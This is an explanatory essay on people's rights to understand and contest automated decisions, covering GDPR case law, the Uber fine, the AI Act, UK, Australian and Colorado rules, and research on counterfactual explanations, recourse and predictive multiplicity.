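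The GDPR requires deployers to tell people about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, or soon afterwards if the data comes from someone else. Deployers usually do this in a privacy notice. A person can also ask under Article 15(1)(h) whether such a decision took place. In either case, the deployer must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

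These articles do not require Ruiz's refusal letter to mention software. Rijo notes that most people discover an automated decision through an access request, but a person who suspects nothing is unlikely to make one.

"Meaningful information" could mean anything from a two-sentence explanation to the whole formula. The CJEU narrowed its meaning in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused CK the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

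Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order, citing a trade secret, but an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that it had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The company had given her nothing more since the ruling, but the city thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough and refused, so she had to go to court again.

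The explanation she had received was little help. The company said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, even though the operator had refused her because of a bad score.

An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that led to each value. To let her check these, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

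The CJEU instead requires the company to explain, in plain terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not an adequate explanation, because most people could not follow it. The company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that the system is complex. The explanation has to be good enough for her to give her point of view and contest the decision.

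According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. How much this helped Ruiz would depend on which data the bank chose to vary. "Without the court judgment on your file, we would have approved the loan" would expose the error at once. "With €300 more monthly income, we would have approved the loan" could be just as true but would lead her to look for a better-paid job. She would be wise to ask for a copy of her data too, since the CJEU treats checking the data's accuracy as part of the separate right to a copy.

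A company that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access if doing so would reveal a trade secret. Such a review would have helped the teachers in Houston, whose employer's supplier kept its scoring method secret. But it depends on an authority with the time and skill to examine the model, because the person may never see it.

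Some national courts have since ruled the same way. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, according to PPC Land. In August 2026 a court in Berlin upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

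François Biltgen, a judge at the CJEU, connects explanations with trust in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (2024), where he describes opaque systems as requiring more and more "blind trust" from the people they affect. An explanation can reduce how much Ruiz has to take on faith. But if it shows that the bank confused her with someone else, she will probably, and justifiably, trust the bank less.

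### Uber and its drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to Uber's app. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

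CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines that resulted from the same complaint. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. *Uber slapped $324 million fine for sharing drivers' personal information* (Corder, 2024) explains that Uber had not disclosed how long it kept their data or named the countries outside Europe that received it. The second, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection, and neither fine dealt with the loss of their accounts.

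The Dutch authority addressed that question in a decision of 17 August 2026, announced four days later. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts with no human involvement. Drivers flagged for suspected fraud lost access temporarily. Those with low ratings could lose it temporarily, or permanently if their ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers could not earn through Uber, so the effect was clearly significant. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, quotes the authority's spokesman as saying that this kept drivers from understanding and challenging what had happened.

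The fine was €824,990,000, which PPC Land puts at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has ended the violations and appealed against the fine, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. Uber told ABC News (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of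 accounts*, 2026) that it had dropped the policies years ago, and that drivers now have human reviews and can appeal.

The disagreement about permanent deactivations is factual, and the courts will have to resolve it. The other arguments are stronger against the size of the fine than against the finding itself. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software flagged for suspected fraud. A brief suspension can still cost someone a week's rent. A later appeal does not change how Uber made the original decision. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these cases first.

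The fine came six years after the complaint, and a driver who lost an account in 2018 had waited eight years. Drivers receive nothing from the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by authorities or courts or were being challenged by companies.

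Knowles and Richards think that enforcement like a publicised fine of this size reassures the public, but it is rare. PPC Land reports that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of its data protection cases between 2018 and 2023.

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two rights that do not require a decision to be solely automated. One, in Article 85, lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account when it monitors the market, but it does not have to reopen the complainant's own case.

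Article 86 is more useful to an individual. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If Ruiz's bank used one, she could ask for an explanation even if a loan officer had made the final decision.

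Article 86 of the AI Act would fill the largest gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, but only for explanations. It gives no right to contest the decision or have someone reconsider it. It also doesn't cover ordinary software outside the Act's definition of AI, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay limited to Chapter III would not directly postpone it. But a deployer could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until they take effect.

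Even if Article 86 already applies, the delay weakens it, because it postpones the Chapter III duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Until that duty begins, Ruiz may have a right to an explanation but no notice that would prompt her to ask for one.

The first court cases on Article 86 of the AI Act are unlikely to settle much. In November 2024 a court in Sofia sent the CJEU 17 questions about a telecoms company's claim against a customer for unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of his fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Billing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The questions in a second case, listed by EU Law Radar, include whether a deployer satisfies Article 86 if an expert has checked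 the software's result. In May 2026, Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* concluded that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86. The CJEU rejected a further request from the Sofia court as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (*Yettel Bulgaria II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed the amendment to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a wider reform package, the Digital Omnibus. Another part, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also wanted to let deployers treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

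Under the second change, Ruiz's bank could automate every refusal without showing that staff were unable to do the work. Ruiz would still have the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so the change would mainly disadvantage people who do not use those rights.

The digital rights group EDRi opposes the change. Its *Beyond Simplification* warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Defenders of automation would probably reply that many applicants want a quick answer and that human loan officers make mistakes too. Those points are reasonable, but they justify fast approvals better than they justify refusals that no one has read.

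The Commission's plan would also have let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was using the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. This could affect anyone collecting evidence for a dispute. If Ruiz asked for her file to sue the bank, the bank might call the request abusive. *Brillen Rottler*, an analysis by the law firm Arthur Cox of a 2026 CJEU ruling on access requests, finds the plan's lower burden of proof at odds with that ruling.

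The member states have resisted some of these changes. In early 2026, the first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, removed the new version of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion. The draft would still let companies refuse abusive access requests, but only if they could demonstrate an abusive intention.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and changes the rules on AI training and cookies. White does not mention Article 22, and what governments finally agreed may differ from an early draft. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by 22 October, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does, so the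 ban remains in force for now.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK has already made a change like the one the Commission proposed. On 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Deployers may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data. But they must give people information about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

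A British applicant who knew her rights could do much the same as Ruiz. But in a case like Uber's, a British regulator would have to find that the safeguards were missing or inadequate, which could mean examining how the company handled individual appeals. The Dutch authority only had to find that software made the decisions and that no exception applied.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making that decision. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty can apply even if a person makes the final decision, and that a spreadsheet with automated formulas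 can count as a program.

Australia's change covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't apply if a loan officer carefully reviews the bank's automated decision, but it gives people much weaker rights. An organisation's privacy policy must state what kinds of information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or support. The organisation doesn't have to tell an applicant that software refused her, or why. The change creates no general right to human review or to contest the decision, though Australians keep their existing rights to see and correct their personal information.

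| Provision | Decisions covered | What people learn | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | General notice, and an explanation on request | Yes, if the deployer relies on a contract or consent; an authorising law must also provide it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No |
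| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes |
| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Significant, and made or substantially supported by a program | A general description in the privacy policy | No |

### A right to contest with no set procedure

The law may give people a right to contest a decision without specifying how. Article 22 of the GDPR gives this right but does not set out what the reviewer must examine, whether a refusal or suspension stays in effect during the review, or whether the person can appeal to anyone else inside the organisation. The GDPR does require deployers to report what they have done about a request within a month, which they can extend by two more months in complicated cases.

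Some legal scholars argue that a right to contest is worth little without a specified procedure. If none is specified, the deployer designs the process for reviewing its own decisions. A bank could invite Ruiz to "share her concerns" through a web form, have an employee run the same data through the same model, and report a month later that it had reconsidered. She would then have to persuade a regulator or a court that this was not a real review.

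The US Fair Credit Billing Act, for example, specifies a procedure for disputing credit card bills. A customer who finds an error has 60 days to dispute it in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. It has to correct the bill or explain in writing why it thinks the bill is right. Meanwhile it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report the customer as delinquent for withholding it.

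The rule about payment during the dispute may matter most. It makes the company bear the cost of delay, which gives it a reason to finish quickly. By contrast, an Uber driver who has lost access to their account loses income every day, while the company loses very little. A similar rule for drivers might restore their access until someone has reviewed the case, unless they seem dangerous to passengers.

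Detailed procedures have drawbacks. A billing error is fairly easy to define and check, but whether someone is a good credit risk may have no clear answer. One timetable would probably not suit both a blocked social media post and a disability benefit. Quick procedures can also be abused. US copyright law protects online platforms from liability if they promptly remove material after a complaint, and people have used false complaints to take down lawful posts. The poster can send a counter-notice, but the material may stay offline for ten working days or more.

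There is also a case for reviewing the whole system. Proposals in the United States have tended to favour audits and impact assessments over individual rights to contest. An audit could find the faulty name-matching rule at Ruiz's bank and protect thousands of customers who would never complain, but it would not reopen her application.

A procedure would also have to settle who has to prove what. If the bank had to show that the court judgment belonged to Ruiz, a mismatched date of birth would be enough to defeat the bank's claim. If Ruiz had to show that the judgment changed the outcome, she would need to know how the model had used it.

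## What a person needs to know to show that a decision was wrong

Someone who contests an automated decision needs evidence that it was wrong, and the right evidence depends on what went wrong. Ana Ruiz has never seen her bank's formula, so it helps to start with an invented lender whose formula is short enough to work out by hand:

score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments + 1

The lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. Tomasz Nowak earns €25,000, and his file shows one missed payment. He scores 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses him.

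If Nowak accepts that the refusal was correct, he will want advice on what to change, which is called algorithmic recourse. For example, he would score 5 if his income were €35,000. But if he never missed a payment, his correct score is 6 and the lender made a mistake. A pay rise might get him a loan next year, but it would leave the mistake on his file.

The lender could also have chosen a different model. Suppose the formula 3 × income − 2 × missed payments, with the same cut-off, predicts repayment equally well. It gives Nowak 5.5, which is enough for approval even with the missed payment.

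| Situation | Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's decision | €25,000 | 1 | 3 | Refusal |
| Nowak earns more | €35,000 | 1 | 5 | Approval |
| The lender corrects his file | €25,000 | 0 | 6 | Approval |
| The lender uses the alternative model | €25,000 | 1 | 5.5 | Approval |

### The smallest change that would have been enough

Computer scientists often propose giving a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. It defines the explanation as a list of the values that produced the score, along with other values that would have produced a different score if everything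 else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The applicant does not need to understand how the model works internally.

Nowak's refusal has more than one such explanation. He would have got the loan if his income had been €10,000 higher, or if he had missed no payments. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs euros against missed payments, and that is not a purely mathematical question. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several explanations may often be more helpful than one.

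Algorithmic recourse considers only changes the person can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, state it as a problem of finding the cheapest one:

minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *a* is a change to it, *f* is the model and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to that applicant. This set can include a higher income, for example, but not a lower age. If no change in the set leads to approval, the applicant has no recourse under the model. For simple models that add up weighted features, like the one Nowak's lender uses, the method can prove that no such change exists.

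Nowak cannot undo a missed payment from last year, so a program looking for recourse would discard "with no missed payments" and advise him to earn more. He would then not see the one fact that could have alerted him to the mistake. The same could happen to many applicants, because a file can easily misreport past events that nobody can change.

Even a change that counts as feasible may be useless. In one of Ustun and colleagues' examples, an applicant wanted to borrow $7,432 over 36 months. One feasible way to get approval was to ask for $912 over seven months and have a telephone, but $912 would not pay for what the applicant needed. Advice can also ignore how changing one thing affects another. A better-paid job would raise Nowak's income but reset his time with his employer, and another lender might count the shorter time against him.

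How much recourse people have depends partly on choices the lender makes. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, some of which relied on fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but the sparser models left some people with no recourse. The typical person who still had recourse had to move at least 39 percentiles on some feature, compared with 20 under the models with more features. One cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover from an old default. An applicant who sees only his own refusal cannot tell whether a similarly accurate model would have given him an easier way to get approved.

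### Two standards for a wrong decision

To contest a decision, a person also needs a standard for judging whether it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues base this standard on the deployer's aims. For example, a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is *normatively* correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

Nobody knows this in advance. The lender has to work with probabilities and choose a cut-off, say a 90% chance of repayment. A decision is *epistemically* correct if it fits what the applicant's true data warrant, which means approval when people with those data really do have a better than 90% chance of repaying. In symbols, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let *p*(*x*) be the true chance of repayment given the correct data *x*. The cut-off is *τ*, the model's estimate is *p̂*, and the data on file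 are *x̃*. Writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

- normatively correct decision: *y*
- epistemically correct decision: 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, otherwise 0
- actual decision: 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, otherwise 0

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A decision can be contestable in one sense but not the other. If a lender refuses an applicant who had a 95% chance of repaying but would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal is epistemically wrong but normatively right. If it refuses an applicant who had a 30% chance of repaying but would have won the lottery and repaid, the refusal is normatively wrong, though no evidence available at the time could have shown it.

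These definitions accept the lender's aims and its cut-off. An applicant who thinks a 90% cut-off is too harsh, or that lenders should not use postcodes, has an ethical complaint, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They start from the deployer's principles because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own rules.

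### Why an odd explanation proves little

An explanation that looks absurd doesn't necessarily show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model has clearly made a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

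Suppose a lender means to approve only people with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves people whose true chance is 26% and refuses those at 20%. An applicant at 20% could point to someone almost identical who would have got the loan. She would have found a real error, but the error was approving the other applicant, and her own refusal was correct.

Two other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour for people similar to one applicant, to show whether each feature raised or lowered the applicant's score. If it shows that asking for a larger loan raised the score, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some similar applicants, though perhaps not by enough to change anyone's decision. Anchors looks for a combination of facts that almost always leads to the same decision for similar people, such as a certain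 type of bank account and a loan of 32 months or more. An applicant might reply that good savings should outweigh a long loan. If she is right, the model may be wrong about some people with long loans and good savings, but she may not be one of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these limits mathematically, but their proofs assume that the applicant's common sense is correct, and often it isn't. For example, a very high income can come with irregular cash flow and therefore a higher risk of default.

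The credit example probably makes absurd explanations look more common than they are. It uses an overfitted model, chosen deliberately, that was right in about 68% of test cases. Approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks. The logical point also holds for better models.

Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review. By that standard, the applicant who should have asked for 38 more has a good case, because anyone who heard it should review the file. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference in standards.

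Counterfactuals can also be strong evidence of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to contest a rejection. Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whose personality test results counted against him. It would help Behm to know that a better result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition lowered the result and had little bearing on the job.

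Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A black woman might find that changing only her race or only her sex in the application makes no difference, but that changing both gets her an interview. Two such characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value. A deployer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also pick one that doesn't show the decision was wrong.

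### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and relevant evidence that the model ignored.

Disagreement among equally good models is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates it with 100 data points and four models. Each model classifies 75 points correctly, any two models disagree on 50, and for every point at least one model predicts "yes" and another predicts "no".

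Two measures capture how much people's predictions depend on the choice of model. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the deployer switched to a single competing model. In data on US defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, a competing model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction to over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

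Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, because whenever their yes-or-no answers differ, one of them must be wrong. If one model is wrong for 20% of people and another for 21%, their answers can differ for at most 41%. But models that give everyone the same yes or no can still produce different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two such models estimating the risk in the same case at 9.3% and 40.0%, which would matter to a borrower whose interest rate depended on the estimate.

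To apply this to one person, Freiesleben and colleagues propose training many models by the same process and counting how many give each answer. Suppose 60 of 100 models would refuse Nowak and 40 would approve him. Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 models are wrong about him, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

The 40% figure shows how unreliable the process is for someone with his data, not the chance that his refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, all 60 models that refuse him are right, including the lender's. The figure is a good reason for a person to look at his case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. Agreement among models also proves little, because a hundred models might all refuse Ruiz based on the same false court judgment.

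Nowak's lender might also have a reason to prefer its own model. The alternative model approves everyone the lender's model approves, plus some others. If exactly half of those extra borrowers repaid, the two models would be equally accurate. But one default can wipe out the profit from several repaid loans, so the lender could reasonably choose the stricter model. The argument from multiplicity applies only if the deployer has no good reason to think its own model is better, and it can have such a reason even when the models are equally accurate.

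The problem may also be smaller than the COMPAS figures suggest. The ambiguity measure counts a person even if only one in a thousand competing models disagrees about them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the key factor is how far the models' predictions overlap, and that multiplicity may be much milder than worst-case analysis implies. If so, a lender could have a human review the cases of the few people on whom its models substantially disagree.

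Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggest a fairly simple way to find those people. The company that builds a system would retrain it with different settings and record how often the versions disagree about each person. They would give this information to deployers, while Freiesleben and colleagues want decision subjects to have it. Frohnapfel and colleagues expect the practice to increase trust in such systems. It might if deployers acted on the information, but an applicant who learned that 40 of 100 equally good models would have approved him might trust the lender less.

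### Wrong data and ignored evidence

Wrong data is usually a simpler ground for a challenge. Nowak needs to prove that he missed no payments and show that correcting the error raises his score enough to change the decision. If his corrected score is 6, the lender can defend the refusal only by arguing against its own model. If he earned €15,000, the correction would raise his score from 1 to 4, and the refusal would stand.

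Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if access", the ability to try a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results. But Nowak would first have to know that his file recorded a missed payment.

Wachter and colleagues think counterfactual explanations can help people find errors in the data used to make a decision. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and an explanation can narrow the search to those that affected the decision. Huang and Grote are less hopeful, because the explanation may leave out the feature that is wrong. They think it would be easier for a bank to show applicants the data it holds about them and ask whether it is correct.

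That is surely the better method for a short loan file. It works less well for a credit agency's file with thousands of entries, where a list of the most influential ones would save a lot of reading.

Evidence the model didn't use can help show that a decision was wrong, even when everything on file is correct. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student could produce drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history. Nowak might have a guarantor, whom the lender's formula cannot take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should be based on all available evidence. They also prove that, on average, an ideal model with more information makes at most as many normatively wrong decisions as one with less.

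The proof assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone and knows exactly what it implies. A real applicant would probably mention the guarantor but not the redundancy notice. The lender may also have no data on how much a guarantor improves the chance of repayment, in which case it would have to negotiate with Nowak. Still, extra information may be the only evidence that can help an applicant if their file is accurate and every good model would refuse them.

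A person may also need expertise to recognise that a decision was wrong. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that can leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern may not apply to him. He would need to know about nutrition and blood disease to make this argument. Even then, a doctor might object that thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

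### What an applicant can obtain

In the EU, Nowak can ask for a copy of his data and compare it with his own bank statements. He can also get a letter from his guarantor. But he cannot train a hundred lending models to see how much the results of equally good models differ, because he has neither the lender's data nor its methods. Only the lender, the company that built the model or an auditor with access to it could show him that.

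Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They compare the person to a patient with a headache, who knows his own habits but cannot tell which matter until a doctor asks about them. A case worker might suggest that Behm test the effect of his personality score. The proposal would cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable.

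One reason to limit the questions is that the answers can reveal the model. If the answers included the score, three questions would be enough to reconstruct the formula of Nowak's lender. An applicant with no income and no missed payments scores 1, one with €10,000 of income and no missed payments scores 3, and one with no income and one missed payment scores −2. Real models are much harder to copy, but Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's credit score. The lender could protect itself by answering only yes or no, and Nowak needs only a yes to "would I have been approved if I had missed no payments?"

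He would need to know even less if the lender had to prove that its decision was fair and complied with the relevant rules, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues it should. The article also points out that people need to know how to contest a decision, which they would not learn from a change in the burden of proof.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability much more broadly, as a property that lets affected people challenge a system's results or influence its future decisions. They score systems from 0 to 1 on eight properties, including explainability, auditing and ease of contestation. They report a score of 0.44 for an illustrative bank loan system, although the listed components add up to about 0.51.

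The weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A system scores 0.30 for using a model that is explainable by design, at most 0.024 for giving users and auditors access to its logs, and 0.007 for publishing data on past appeals, such as success rates. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right that explanations rarely show whether a particular decision was wrong, these weights are misplaced for someone like Nowak. His lender could raise its score considerably without making the false entry any easier to find. Moreira and colleagues also recommend that the bank let applicants simulate changes to their applications, which would help him more.

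### Why a deployer might withhold the evidence

The main objection to all this is that deployers have little reason to give people evidence against their own decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and say their account suits cases in which both sides want the right answer.

A lender has some incentive to find its wrong refusals, because it loses business when it refuses people who would repay. If a loan earns it €600 and a review costs €50, reviews would pay for themselves if at least one in twelve found a good borrower. But a benefits office saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, and a platform that wrongly closes an account may lose almost nothing. Evidence of multiplicity, where equally accurate models reach different decisions about the same person, is especially awkward for these organisations because it could give thousands of people grounds for a challenge at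 once.

Deployers can also object that they would have to train and check extra models, risk exposing trade secrets, and read whatever applicants sent in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without evidence, and that a deployer that can't provide it perhaps should not automate the decision. They add that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this evidence, though the CJEU has not expressly required that much.

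The objection about cost is much weaker for some kinds of evidence than for others. Training a hundred models is expensive, but showing Nowak his file and recalculating one score is not, and neither would reveal the lender's formula.

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations partly because deployers can produce them easily and without disclosing how a model works. The same advantages make them attractive to a deployer that would rather not help people challenge its decisions.

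## Asking the organisation to look again: human review and appeals

Suppose Tomasz Nowak has bank statements proving he never missed a payment. They won't get him the loan unless someone at the lender reads them and can change the decision. Many laws and company policies provide for human review, but few describe what the reviewer has to do.

Colorado's law is more detailed than most. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas that include lending, housing, jobs, education and public benefits. It covers any decision that software "materially influenced", so a bank can't avoid the law merely by having a loan officer sign the refusal.

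### From a refusal to a new decision

If Ana Ruiz had applied to a bank in Colorado, the bank would have had to tell her beforehand that it used software in its lending decisions, though a prominent public notice would have been enough. Within 30 days of refusing her, it would have had to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It would also have had to explain how to get more information, correct her data and ask for a human review. Lenders can add any missing details to the refusal notices they already send under federal credit law.

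The act leaves much of the detail to rules written by the state's attorney general. The first draft of those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It required deployers to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to disclose any score that was among them. "Internal standards or policies" would not count as a reason.

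A specific reason can still be of little use. The August draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's October comment, argues that people need to know how a fact counted against them. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if told that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, they can check the record or question whether the employer applied the criterion properly.

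Ruiz would do better to ask for the data itself, which would show her the other woman's court judgment. Under the August draft, her word that the entry was wrong would then have been enough if the bank had got it from someone else and had no documents to support it. The bank would have had to make the decision again with the corrected data and send her the result. Where possible, it would also have had to suspend the adverse outcome until it had corrected the data. Suspension would matter more to a tenant about to lose a lease than to Ruiz, because a refused loan leaves little to suspend.

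The attorney general adopted a revised version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, notes that this version is not yet final and sets out its deadlines. A deployer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. If Ruiz's bank took all the time allowed and she replied to each letter on the same day, she would have an answer 75 days after the refusal, or 90 if she asked for more information first. By then she might well have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

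### What the reviewer has to do

Under the act, a meaningful human review is done by someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained and must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", which for Nowak would mean his bank statements. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the purpose and limits of the software's output and the factors that produced it, and must not default to that output.

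Businesses have tried to narrow the human review requirement. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This reading omits the duties to weigh primary evidence and not to default to the output. Under it, a trained manager with that authority could comply by glancing at Nowak's score and confirming it.

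The August draft added conditions about the reviewer's position in the organisation. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. These conditions address a weakness that training cannot fix, because a bank employee who understands the model well may still uphold its refusals if they know that the head of lending dislikes reversals.

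The draft also distinguished between two kinds of mistake, using the example of a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay the rent. In one version, the file lists breaches of the rental agreement but omits the finding that the tenant was not at fault for some of them. Checking the software would not help, because it would still lack that information. The reviewer therefore has to read the tenant's evidence. In the other version, the file is correct and shows a tenant who always paid on time and broke no rules. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and has to examine the software, or decide the case afresh if the landlord can't repair the software.

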